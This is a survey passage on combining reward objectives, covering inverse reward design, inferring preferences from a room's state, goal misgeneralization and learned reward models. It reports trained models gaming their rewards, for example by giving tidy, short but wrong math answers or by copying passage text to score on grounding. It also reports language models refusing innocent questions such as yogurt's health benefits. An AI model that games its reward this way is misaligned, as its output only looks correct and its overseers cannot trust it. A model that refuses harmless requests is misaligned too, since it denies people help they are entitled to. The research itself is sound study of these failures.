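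Tuning the rewards separately saved time and reduced regret in the main grid-world study, and again when 60 people tuned a reward for the robot arm. To find out when separate tuning helps, Ratner and colleagues varied how many of the five terrains appeared on each map. Separate tuning helped most with three or four terrains per map and had little or no advantage with two or five. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference in participants' ratings of ease remained significant. With two terrains the trade-off is easy under either method, and with five the designer has to weigh all the terrains against each other on every map. Separate tuning reduced regret with three, five, seven and nine maps, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five maps.

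These results cover less than a household designer would want. Participants saw the path that the true reward produces and adjusted the weights with sliders until the robot followed it, so they had no chance to forget a feature. The robot then planned with the average of its beliefs, which works for a terrain that appears on some of the maps. But if a variable appears in none of the environments and the prior centres on zero, the robot acts as if the variable doesn't matter.

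### When the evidence conflicts

The same multiplication can combine different types of evidence. *MAVRL* (2026) gives each type of feedback its own likelihood and infers one distribution over rewards from all of them, so nobody has to weight the types by hand. This is the right procedure if every likelihood is roughly correct.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider what happens when one of them is badly wrong. Alice says she wants the healthy avocado toast, but she nearly always eats cake. A method that learns from her words is confident that she prefers toast, and a method that learns from her choices is confident that she prefers cake. Every possible true reward makes one of these conclusions very improbable, so the product is tiny everywhere, and whichever reward comes out on top does so more or less by accident. They would prefer the robot to retreat to a wide range of possible rewards,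 do whatever is useful under most of them, and keep its options open on the rest. They want four things from such a distribution:

- **Room for independent errors.** Each input may be wrong about different features, so the distribution should include every reward that takes its cake weight from one input, its toast weight from either, and so on.
- **Intermediate trade-offs.** Alice can fly for $1 in nine hours, $2 in five, $6 in two or $9 in one. If one input strongly favours cheap flights and the other fast ones, the truth may favour one of the two flights in the middle.
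- **Usefulness.** Where both inputs lead to the same behaviour, the distribution should too. The strong version requires this for each feature separately. The medium version requires it only when the inputs agree on every feature, and the weak version only when all the feature-by-feature mixtures agree as well.
- **Balance.** Rewards drawn from the distribution should lead to each input's behaviour about equally often.

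Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), works with behaviour instead of averaging the weights:

1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs. In a share b of them the robot optimises one input reward, and in the rest it optimises the other.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to fit a single reward to the whole set, as if one person had produced it.
4. Repeat to build up a distribution of rewards.

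A robot that optimises any reward from this distribution produces, on average, a blend of the two inputs' behaviours. Its true return is therefore a blend of theirs and can't be lower than the worse input's. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove this for a robot with the same degree of randomness as in the simulated runs, and call it the best possible bound on regret.

The bound doesn't keep the robot from breaking the vase. A robot with only the cooking objective is indifferent between Careful and Fast, so it breaks the vase in about half of its runs. A robot with only the cleaning objective nearly always breaks it, and a robot with any blend of the two breaks it at least half the time.

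A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates runs from all 2ⁿ feature-by-feature mixtures, where n is the number of features on which the inputs differ. The other five methods in the comparison work directly with the weights. "Sum" adds the inputs. "Gaussian" puts a bell curve around their average. "Blended inputs" uses all the weighted averages of the two inputs, and "blended mixtures" uses all the weighted averages of the feature-by-feature mixtures. "Uniform points" gives each mixture the same probability.

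| Method | Usefulness | Independent errors | Intermediate trade-offs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | medium | no | no | no |
| Gaussian | none | yes | yes | no |
| Blended inputs | medium | no | no | roughly |
| Blended mixtures | weak | yes | yes | roughly |
| Uniform points | weak | yes | no | yes |
| MIRD | strong | no | no | yes |
| MIRD-IF | weak | yes | yes | yes |

Merging objectives by adding them is risky because the sum fails the strong version of usefulness. Suppose one plan makes a perfect dinner, scoring 10 for cooking and 0 for cleaning, another makes the floor perfect, scoring 0 for cooking and 10 for cleaning, and both leave the vase intact. A third plan scores 8 on each but breaks the vase. The cooking objective alone would choose the first plan and the cleaning objective alone the second, but their sum chooses the third, by 16 to 10. Neither objective mentions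 the vase, and either one alone would have left it intact. MIRD would also keep it intact here, but the household would get only a dinner or a clean floor.

### Acting usefully or keeping the true reward possible

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the methods on a small grid called Cooking. A robot can turn flour into dough and dough into either cake or toast, or it can turn flour directly into pasta. None of these steps can be undone. The robot planned with a version of attainable utility preservation, Turner's penalty for losing the ability to pursue other goals, and drew those goals from each method's distribution.

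In the most revealing test, one input gave 3 points for cake and none for toast, the other gave 3 for toast and none for cake, and both gave 1 for pasta. If each input might have a wrong weight, cake and toast may both be worth nothing and Alice may want pasta, so the robot should save the flour. It did so under MIRD-IF, Gaussian, blended mixtures and uniform points.

But each input, followed on its own, leads to something made from dough. If the robot trusts the inputs on this point, it should make the dough, as MIRD did. If they are wrong, making the dough is a mistake, even though the set-up is the same. The more a method relies on what the inputs agree about, the less it can recover when they agree on something wrong. Every distribution involves this trade-off, and the better choice depends on how the inputs went wrong. Relying on their agreement, as MIRD does, seems reasonable if each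 designer tested a reward carefully for a particular task. MIRD-IF is safer if somebody mistyped or guessed individual weights.

Too much doubt can also keep the robot from doing something both inputs favour. In another test, the two inputs gave cake weights of 1 and about 0.1, and gave little weight to anything else. The robot baked the cake under every method except Gaussian, whose distribution for the cake weight had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71. That distribution implies a chance of about 22% that Alice dislikes cake, which was enough to stop the robot.

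In the balance test, one input gave toast a weight of 1 and the other gave cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7. Making dough and then stopping would have kept both foods possible. Agents using the summed reward always went on to make toast. Agents using MIRD and MIRD-IF were best at avoiding this, but they sometimes did nothing, because inverse reinforcement learning had inferred from a batch of toast-making runs that dough was bad.

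Allowing for independent errors doesn't solve the problem when both inputs ignore a variable. If both give the vase a weight of zero, every feature-by-feature mixture does too, so "uniform points" assigns no probability to any other weight. It would make more sense to apply inverse reward design to each input first, which turns an untested zero into a wide range of possible weights, and then combine the results. The robot would then be uncertain about the vase's value, but it would still need evidence from another source to learn it.

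### Evidence from the state of the room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) points out that people have usually been acting in a place for some time before a robot arrives, and have arranged it to suit themselves. The unbroken vase is therefore one piece of evidence that they care about it, because if they were indifferent, somebody would probably have knocked it over by now.

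Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase has a 10% chance of breaking it each day, and a person who cares has a 1% chance. The vase then has a 4% chance of surviving 30 days with the first person and a 74% chance with the second. Finding it intact after 30 days therefore multiplies the odds that the person cares by about 17.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, does this for all possible rewards at once. It considers every history that could have led to the present state s₀ and looks for the weights θ that make this state most probable:

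$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

The probability of a history comes from a model in which people usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one the designer specified, with a weight that sets the balance between them.

Shah and colleagues compared this with the specified reward alone, with a penalty for any change in the features, and with relative reachability, which penalises the loss of reachable states.

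| Agent | Vase on the path | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard | Far-off vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified reward only | fails | fails | fails | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Penalty for changed features | succeeds | fails | fails | partly | fails | succeeds |
| Relative reachability | succeeds | succeeds | fails | partly | fails | succeeds |
| Simulating the past | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

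In one test, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The agent with a penalty for changed features broke the train at once, to stop its position from changing. The battery test shows the main advantage of inference over side-effect penalties. In this test the train needs a new battery to keep running, and the hard version rewards the robot only for standing at a door. Both penalties treat using up a battery as damage. The inferring robot observed that one battery was gone and the train was still running, concluded that people want it to run, and delivered the next battery.

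The far-off vase shows what the method can't learn. It stands on the robot's route, but nowhere near any route that Alice would have taken. The vase is therefore equally likely to be intact whether or not she cares about it, so the robot learns nothing about her preference and breaks the vase. When the experimenters didn't tell the robot where Alice had started, it avoided breaking the vase, but mostly by luck, because the histories it considered then included some in which she would have passed the vase.

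Even good evidence of this kind reveals little about how much of one thing people would give up for another. The state of the room shows that people took some trouble over the vase, but not whether they would give up 2 points of floor cleanliness for it, which the robot needs to know. The inference also depends on how long the robot assumes people have been around. If it assumes too long a history, it still learns what to leave alone, but it underestimates people's interest in tasks. For example, if it finds two apples in a basket and assumes people had 100 steps to collect them, it will infer that nobody much wanted apples.

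The inferred reward can also work against the designer's request. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a messy room, from which a robot would infer that Alice doesn't value tidiness. The household's floor starts at 3 out of 10, so by the same reasoning the robot would discount the cleaning objective. The paper suggests splitting the inferred reward into a part for the task Alice was pursuing and a part for what she wants to keep unchanged, and adding only the second part to the specified reward. People who pursue different tasks in the same house probably want to keep most of the same things unchanged, which might help to separate the two parts.

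All these tests used small grids, with a handwritten list of features and a perfect model of how the world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with trained neural networks. Its algorithm could take a single snapshot of a simulated body in motion and reproduce the skill that had produced it. This shows that the inference can work outside a grid, but copying one movement is much simpler than working out what a family wants to keep in its kitchen.

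### The passenger and the dice

Watching people act gives more evidence than looking at what they left behind, but it raises a similar difficulty. In *Goal completion*, Armstrong imagines an AI that has to fly a passenger to a space station. It can change the rocket's speed by up to 3 units per turn in either direction, and its stated reward is −1 for every turn before it docks. The designer left out that a change of 3 kills the passenger and a change of 2 is uncomfortable. The rocket also has dice in its windscreen, which fly off if it overshoots the station.

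The AI watches experts fly the route. They speed up by 1 unit per turn for the first half of the journey and slow down by 1 unit per turn for the second. The passenger survives and the dice stay attached on every flight. An AI that considered only what varies in the demonstrations would treat these two outcomes alike, even though the passenger's survival is worth 1,000 points and the dice are worth nothing.

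The AI can tell the two cases apart by working out what it would have done with the stated reward alone. It would have accelerated by 3, which is faster but kills the passenger. The experts accepted a slower journey to avoid this, so something about it must be bad. They gave up nothing to keep the dice attached, because the fastest route doesn't overshoot the station anyway. A commenter on the post put this in optimisation terms, saying that only the passenger constraint is binding. The experts' behaviour therefore gives no evidence about the dice, just as a lava-free test gives none about lava, and the AI keeps its prior over the dice's weight.

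The household robot can use the same test. If people have regularly mopped slowly around a vase when they could have mopped fast, they have given up time to protect it, which is evidence that they value it. The vase's survival is not evidence of this if it stood on a high shelf, where mopping could not have broken it.

Such evidence gives a lower limit on a value. In a second *Goal completion* post, the station is 36 squares away, and the experts' route takes three turns longer than the best route with accelerations of 2, which uses eight of them. The demonstrations imply that the total penalty for those eight accelerations is at least 3 points, but the true total is 80. Since the experts never accelerate by 2 or by 3, the AI also can't learn how much worse death is than discomfort. Armstrong suggests adding demonstrations from emergencies, such as a rocket with urgent medical supplies, where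 a good pilot would accept discomfort but not a death.

Discomfort is harder to infer than death, because the AI has a variable for whether the passenger is alive but none for how the passenger feels. No reward built only from the features it knows makes the experts' behaviour optimal. The usual algorithm can still match the experts' average time to dock by flying too fast on some trips and never docking on others, though the experts do neither. The AI has to invent a new feature, such as "accelerated by 2 in either direction". If it could invent any feature, it could explain each observed action with a separate one, and the result would be useless in a new situation. Armstrong therefore wants a short list of plausible candidates and thinks people should review them.

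A more basic objection is that people do many things for reasons other than their values. A commenter asked whether the AI would also sit still for ten turns if human pilots spent ten turns on a paper checklist before moving. Armstrong conceded that separating biases from values is a serious problem, but thought that an AI that mistook some biases for values might waste a lot of effort without doing terrible harm. That is plausible for a checklist, but less so for a harmful habit, such as a household's habit of mopping so fast that things break.

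### Untaught or unimportant

The passenger and the dice differ in a way that is obvious to anyone who knows what a passenger is. Recent methods take this kind of background knowledge from language models. In Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), *Masked IRL*, a robot arm learns to hand over a mug from demonstrations with short instructions attached. A language model reads each instruction and marks which of 19 state variables matter for it. Training then penalises the reward model whenever its score changes in response to a variable marked as irrelevant:

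$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\big|$$

where mⱼ is 1 if variable j matters and 0 otherwise, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to variable j. The method did up to 15% better than earlier ones that use language, with as little as a 4.7th of the data.

This approach also uses indifference, but a language model determines where to apply it. For the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", the correct mask keeps only the positions of the arm and the laptop, so training makes the reward insensitive to the person's position. That was right in the experiment, where the true preference concerned only the laptop. In a merged objective, this reward would be safe only if another component covered the person.

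Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, separate the reasons a feature might have no reliable weight. Their example is a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee, steers it carefully around a laptop, and pays little attention to how close it comes to people. An apple also lies on the table. From patterns in the demonstrations and the judgement of a language model, the robot sorts the features into three groups and gives each a different prior:

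| Feature | Prior for its weight |
|---|---|
| Well taught (the laptop) | what the demonstrations implied |
| Relevant but poorly taught (the person) | flat, so that any value is possible |
| Irrelevant (the apple) | close to zero |

A plain sum can't make this distinction because it uses the same zero for the person and the apple. The robot then shows its user pairs of trajectories that differ mainly in the poorly taught features and explains which features to look at. In simulation, this prior did up to 30.8% better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and they worked better together.

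The result depends mostly on the sorting, and a mistake in it could be harmful. If the language model groups the vase with the apple because the task description mentions only floors and dinners, the prior will keep the vase's weight near zero, and the robot will have no reason to ask about it.

Another approach makes sure every listed feature varies. Like Shi and Knox's method, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) relies on choices between invented trajectories. It draws each feature's value at random from its feasible range, and the pairs differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to judge. Testing in a tidy room might never compare a broken vase with an intact one, but an invented pair can compare an intact vase and a floor at 7 with a broken vase and a floor at 9. The household's choice would show whether the vase is worth more than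 2 points.

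## Learned reward models: scores for things they were not trained to judge

A language model whose reward comes mostly from a harmlessness score may refuse to list the health benefits of yogurt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) found in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that the reward model producing that score rated such refusals highly, while a different harmlessness model, not used in training, rated them poorly.

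Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a weighted sum of a harmlessness score and a helpfulness score. They put the weights in the prompt as an instruction, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", so that one model could learn every trade-off. Both scores came from small reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. After training, they tried weights from all helpfulness to all harmlessness and scored the responses again with a second reward model for each objective.

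On HH-RLHF prompts, the settings that favoured harmlessness did worse on both new scores, whereas a trade-off would have raised one and lowered the other. This happened with every training method in the comparison, which suggests that the original reward model caused it. It didn't happen on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful requests, where refusing is usually right. The harmlessness model therefore worked on dangerous requests but failed on innocent ones, probably because it was trained mostly on requests that deserved a refusal.

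Lee and colleagues don't count how many innocent questions the models refused, and BeaverTails isn't quite as clean a contrast as they suggest. One of its prompts asks which animals a person can hunt for fun, and their model refused to answer that too when all the weight was on harmlessness.

They also found that the original helpfulness and harmlessness models put two responses in the same order 26% of the time on both datasets, where chance would give 50%. On BeaverTails, much of this conflict is real, because a helpful answer to a dangerous request does harm. But the two scores conflict just as often on HH-RLHF, which includes harmless questions, such as ones about yogurt. Some of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may therefore come from the reward models themselves.

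### How a comparison becomes a score

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, set out the two usual ways to train a reward model. In the more common one, a person sees a prompt x and two responses, and chooses one of them. Training adjusts the network's score r to make this quantity small, on average, over all the choices:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

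Here y_c is the chosen response, y_r is the rejected one, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. A gap of 2 points corresponds to an 88% probability that people choose the higher-scoring response. The other way is to have people rate each response on attributes such as correctness or verbosity, then train the network to minimise the squared difference between its ratings and theirs.

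A learned reward model has no built-in way to leave a response unscored or ignore part of it. The cleaning objective f is a formula with no variable for the vase, but a network that scores photographs of the room takes in the vase as input along with the floor, so its score will usually change when the vase breaks. A learned reward model is therefore almost never indifferent in the formal sense, U(y, z) = u(y). How its score changes with an outside variable depends on what that variable happened to correlate with in the training data.

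A model that minimizes squared error on ratings gives each input the average rating of all the training examples that look the same to it. Suppose people rated only floors, and the floors averaged 8 in rooms with an intact vase and 5 in rooms with a broken one. In a photo too dark to show the floor, the best prediction is 8 if the vase is intact and 5 if it is broken, so Careful scores 3 points higher than Fast. If the photos had come from households that clean fast, broken vases might have appeared with cleaner floors, and the robot would then earn points for breaking one.

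Comparisons can produce the yogurt refusals in a similar way. Take a reward model that scores a response as w_a·a + w_b·b, where a is a feature for avoiding harm and b is a feature for refusing. Suppose that in every training pair the winner avoids harm by refusing, and the loser does neither. The winner then scores higher by w_a + w_b, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. If people choose the refusal 88% of the time, the sum is 2. Ordinary gradient descent, starting from zero, changes both weights equally at every step, so each ends up at 1.

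For the yogurt question, answering does no harm, so a is 1 whether the model answers or refuses. The refusal still gets an extra point for b, so the reward model predicts that people would prefer it 73% of the time. Comparisons from innocent questions would correct this. If people preferred the answer in 88% of those comparisons, w_b would have to be −2 and w_a 4. Refusing would still score 2 points more than answering for a dangerous request, but 2 points less for the yogurt question.

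A feature that never differs within a pair gets no adjustment, so in this small model its weight would stay at zero and the feature would not affect the score. In a neural network, however, features share parameters, so training on one can change the response to another.

Comparisons don't fix the zero point either, since adding 10 to every score for the same prompt leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. Lee and colleagues point out that a refusal can score above zero on one harmlessness model and below zero on the other. For reward models that learned from comparisons, this difference in sign is weak evidence by itself. The models they trained on the first score learned to refuse, which is stronger evidence.

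### A rule that favours refusing

A hand-written rule can spread refusals too. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. Some questions were safe to answer, some were risky and some were ambiguous. The simplest reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusing. A second reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check for evidence from the image. A much larger model then judged how often the outputs exploited the reward without doing the task (reward hacking).

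| Reward | Clear cases, 2 billion parameters | Ambiguous cases, 2 billion parameters | Clear cases, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6% | 48.1% | 18.3% |
| Form and reference answer | 25.5% | 30.6% | 11.9% |
| Form, answer and image keywords | 27.7% | 36.7% | – |

The reference answer gives the reward some information about whether a question should be answered, and this helped at both sizes. The image keywords made the results worse, since a model can name plausible objects whether or not the image contains them. Using a larger model also helped, but under the form-only reward, 54.9% of the largest model's outputs were still worse than before reinforcement learning.

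Reinforcement learning also created some of these failures. In several settings, hacking was more common among outputs whose reward had gone up than among all outputs.

### When each score is valid and the sum still fails

A merged objective can go wrong even if every component scores what it should. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the reward for correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards must together have risen from about 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2, as the model learned to give short, correctly formatted answers that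 were wrong.

A perfect answer would have scored 3, so the sum still ranked the right outcome highest. The trouble arose on the way there. Yuan and colleagues used GRPO, a training method that generates a group of answers to each problem and compares each total R_j with the rest of the group:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A_j more likely and answers with a negative A_j less likely. Suppose a group has eight answers. One is correct but untidy and too long, and its rewards total 1. The other seven are wrong but tidy and short, and their rewards total 2 each. The average is 1.875, so training makes the only correct answer less likely. Once all eight answers in a group are wrong, they all get the same reward for correctness, so that reward has no effect on the update.

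The next table gives Yuan and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three mathematics tests. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. PPO is an older method that does not compare answers within a group.

| Training | Correct | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
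| GRPO, correctness weighted double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Doubling the relative weight of correctness recovered less than half of the loss. With weights of 1.5 for correctness and 0.75 each for tidiness and brevity, an answer that is correct but neither tidy nor short scores 1.5, the same as one that is tidy and short but wrong, so training does not favor the correct answer.

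Normalising did better because it favours rare successes. If only four of the wrong answers in the group of eight are tidy and short, and the other three fail on everything, the correct answer still has a below-average total, 1 against a mean of 1.125. After normalisation it gets about +2.6 for correctness and −1 for each of the other two rewards, which puts it above average. If all seven wrong answers are tidy and short, it gets +2.6 for correctness and −2.6 for each of the other two, so it stays below average even after normalisation.

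Yuan and colleagues' own method adjusts the weights during training. A reward gains weight when it is lower than the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving, and the weights always average 1. This was the only method in the table that made the model more accurate than before training.

The failure is less general than the name "aggregation-induced reward hacking" suggests. Under PPO, the same equal-weight sum lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, though format also improved much less. With GRPO on a weaker model, equal weights raised accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9. Part of the problem was that equal weights did not match the designers' priorities. If they had cared about the three rewards equally, the collapsed model would have been the better one, with an average score of 75.4 against 66.8 for the model trained with adaptive weights.

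The pattern also appeared when Yuan and colleagues rewarded answers for correctness and good citations. On one set of questions, equal weights lowered Llama 3.1 8B's correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8 and raised its citation score from 38.9 to 71.7, while adaptive weights raised them to 65.3 and 77.0. On open-ended prompts, where the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, equal weights worked nearly as well as adaptive ones. The Qwen model scored 78.9 overall with equal weights and 79.5 with adaptive ones. Those three rewards mostly rise together. But ArmoRM scored the answers in both training and testing, so this experiment could not have revealed a mistake in ArmoRM.

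In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a similar collapse in an agent that answers questions by searching. The reward added points for a correct answer and for grounding, meaning that the words of the answer appeared in the retrieved passages. It subtracted points for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. The agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions at step 500 but only 19.9% at step 1,000. By then the training score had risen to about 0.50, grounding was at 88% and the agent needed only about one search per question. An agent can score well on grounding even by copying the wrong phrase from a passage.

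At step 1,302 the agent's outputs grew until they hit the length limit, and training broke down. Verma doubled the limit, and the same thing happened at step 1,416. Verma concludes that neither the limit nor the weights were to blame, because a sum always rewards good behaviour whether or not the answer is right. This is slightly overstated, since a large enough weight on correctness would make any right answer outscore any wrong one. But that weight wouldn't help with questions the agent never gets right, where it can earn points only for behaviour. Grounding and correctness are complements, like health and wealth in Bacchus and Grove's example, and a plain sum can't represent that. Verma's remedy was to count the other scores only to the extent that the answer was correct.

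### Length and other correlated attributes

Length can mislead a reward model even when its training data includes answers of every length. People often prefer a more detailed answer, so the winners in a set of comparisons tend to be longer, and the model may learn to score length itself. Length stops indicating quality once another system starts producing long answers to raise its score. Shortness can cause the same problem. Lee and colleagues' humour score comes from a classifier that favours brief, casual replies over long explanations, so a system can raise that score without being funny.

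One repair, ODIN, models length separately by training one reward function for quality and another for length. Zhang and colleagues tested it on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. When they trained a language model on the ODIN reward, its quality fell, as measured by a larger reward model trained on data from that other source. Correcting for length alone seems not to be enough, presumably because other attributes also correlate with quality in the data.

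Zhang and colleagues instead trained one network with two outputs, one on comparisons between answers and the other on separate ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Both outputs used the same internal features, so the network could learn distinctions from the ratings that a choice between two answers doesn't reveal.

They compared this joint model with several others in two tests. In one, they trained a language model on the reward. In the other, they had the language model write up to 405 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses should improve quality, but it also makes it more likely that the chosen response is one the reward model overrated.

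- GRM, which adds a text-writing task to stabilise the reward model, did well in the training test. In the other test, quality fell as the number of responses grew.
- Two separately trained models, one for comparisons and one for attributes, resisted reward hacking better than GRM and ODIN. But when choosing among many responses, the pair did worse than the comparison model alone, because the attribute model was weak.
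- The joint model clearly beat all the others in both tests, even when it used only the output that had learned from comparisons.

Joint training also improved the attribute scores. With the same attribute data, a joint model with 7 billion parameters outperformed a baseline with 70 billion. But adding a weak component to a merged reward model made the merged score worse than one of its parts.

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the comparison output works so well by itself. If r_s is its score and r_m is the average of the predicted attribute scores, then under certain conditions

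$$r_m(x, y) \ge c\, r_s(x, y) - \varepsilon$$

for some constants c and ε. A response with a high comparison score therefore can't have very low predicted attributes, provided that c is positive and ε is small. The proof assumes that the attributes, taken together, go up with people's choices. That is reasonable for coherence and correctness. It is less safe for attributes that pull apart, like helpfulness and harmlessness in Lee and colleagues' data. The theorem also concerns predicted attributes, so if the network's idea of harmlessness includes refusing, a response can satisfy the inequality and still be a useless refusal.

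### Which repair fits which cause

These failures have different causes, and a repair for one may do nothing for another.

| Cause | Typical result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: the score meets cases unlike its training data | Refusals of innocent questions | Comparisons from the missing cases, or a gate |
| Correlation: an attribute goes along with quality in the data | High scores for length | Ratings of separate attributes, or pairs that differ in only one |
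| Scale: one score varies much more than the rest | One component decides almost everything | Normalising each score |
| Difficulty: some rewards are much easier to earn | Tidy wrong answers | Adaptive weights, or a gate |
| Chance: the training run happened to go one way | Similar reward models disagree | An ensemble |

Components can differ in scale regardless of what they cover. If helpfulness scores range over 10 points and harmlessness scores over 1, harmlessness has little effect on an equally weighted sum. Lee and colleagues met this problem in MO-ODPO, which uses the weighted sum to pick the better of two responses and trains on the winner. Without a common scale, the score that varies most would decide the winner, so the method rescales every score to run from roughly 0 to 1. Even after rescaling, the model in their tests behaved in much the same way whatever the weights. They suspect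 that the base model's responses did not differ enough for the weights to matter.

Normalising can also exaggerate trivial differences. If every plan's floor score is between 6.9 and 7.0, rescaling stretches that tenth of a point to the full range from 0 to 1. Normalising also can't supply a missing variable. If the designer rescales each of the household's scores so that the best of the three plans gets 1 and the worst gets 0, Careful totals 1.67 and Fast totals 2, and the vase still breaks. Verma also tried GDPO and calls it "the per-channel idea that failed".

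An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the designer combines by taking the average or the minimum. Zhang and colleagues' main complaint about ensembles is the cost of training several models. A more serious limit is that models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In the two-feature example, training changes w_a and w_b equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. If every member of the ensemble starts near zero, they all end up giving about 1 point for refusing, and neither the average nor the minimum will help. Models from different sources are more useful. Lee and colleagues noticed the yogurt refusals only because a second harmlessness model disagreed with the first.

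Adaptive weights can make an error of scope worse because they increase the weight of whichever component has the lowest score. If a harmlessness model wrongly marks down ordinary answers, its score will lag behind the others and its weight will grow. Yuan and colleagues warn that their method balances rewards without checking whether the rewards are right.

### Extending preferences by machine learning

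The reward models above extrapolate by accident, but in 2019 Armstrong proposed extrapolating deliberately, as part of a plan to combine a person's partial preferences into one utility function. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI does most of the inference about what people want, and people supply the assumptions that make it possible.

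In the plan, the AI collects fragments of preference and groups the ones that involve similar ideas. It then uses machine learning to extend each group to every possible world, puts the results on a common scale and adds them up. A fear of being mugged, for instance, might become a dislike of violence and theft in any world. Like the indifferent extensions in Armstrong's toy model, this dislike would not depend on anything else in those worlds, but it would still produce a score for violence and theft in every world, however different from ours.

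Armstrong thought that standard machine learning could already do this step, with its usual problems. A reader objected with the example of valuing positive conscious experience. To extend that preference to every possible world, the AI would have to decide whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having such an experience. Nobody knows how to do that, and clustering similar examples won't solve the problem. The reader suggested that people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, and that an AI might first need to learn how they do it.

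Armstrong replied that the question belonged to a different part of the plan, which connects ideas in people's heads to things in the world, and agreed that standard machine learning was not ready for that. The problem is just as hard there, because a network that had learned from people and animals would give a simulated brain some score, but nothing in its training would ensure that the score was right.

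The objection is weaker when the new cases are close to the old ones. A model that can recognise clean floors in a thousand kitchens will probably recognise them in the next one. Armstrong's plan partly allows for this by giving less weight to preferences about extreme situations. Armstrong also suggests a slight general bias against creating such situations.

### When a concept comes apart

In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong defines model splintering as the breakdown of the features or concepts underlying a goal. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend the goal beyond that breakdown. Some concepts have one obvious extension, as when a car in a new colour is still a car, but others have several. For example, "temperature" once covered both a physical quantity and the feeling of being hot, which science now treats separately.

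One of Armstrong's examples is an AI that gets its reward from pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad", so the expression and the word predict the reward equally well. The AI then learns to change the text, so it can produce a sad face labelled "happy". The old reward doesn't determine whether that picture should be rewarded. Armstrong wants the AI to notice that the two features no longer always match and to produce several candidate rewards, each of which fits the original data.

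Deciding which features to consider is harder. Armstrong describes images that show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could use hundreds, because every curve of either digit is enough to predict the label. New unlabeled images can narrow the list. If many of them show a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "the top digit" and "the bottom digit". If they instead mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful candidates are different.

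Armstrong's formal version compares the predictions of an old description of the world with those of a new one. For example, the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature. A model of bouncing atoms can reproduce that law as an average if all the atoms are of one type, but may match it only roughly if there are several types. A reward defined in the old description can have several natural translations into the new one. If they agree in every case that is likely to arise, the AI can carry on. If they disagree, Armstrong recommends that it become more cautious or ask a person. This would limit caution to cases where the goal has become ambiguous, whereas a side-effect penalty applies everywhere.

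Researchers have tested the idea on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs from left to right, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still ran skilfully to the end and often missed the coin, although it had been their only source of reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that slightly varying the coin's position in training prevented this. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in new levels.

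In *CoinRun* (2023), the agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end, then explored new levels without receiving any reward. An algorithm compared the new scenes with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training and produced two candidate rewards. A "prudent" agent then maximised their average, and *CoinRun* reports that it generalised correctly.

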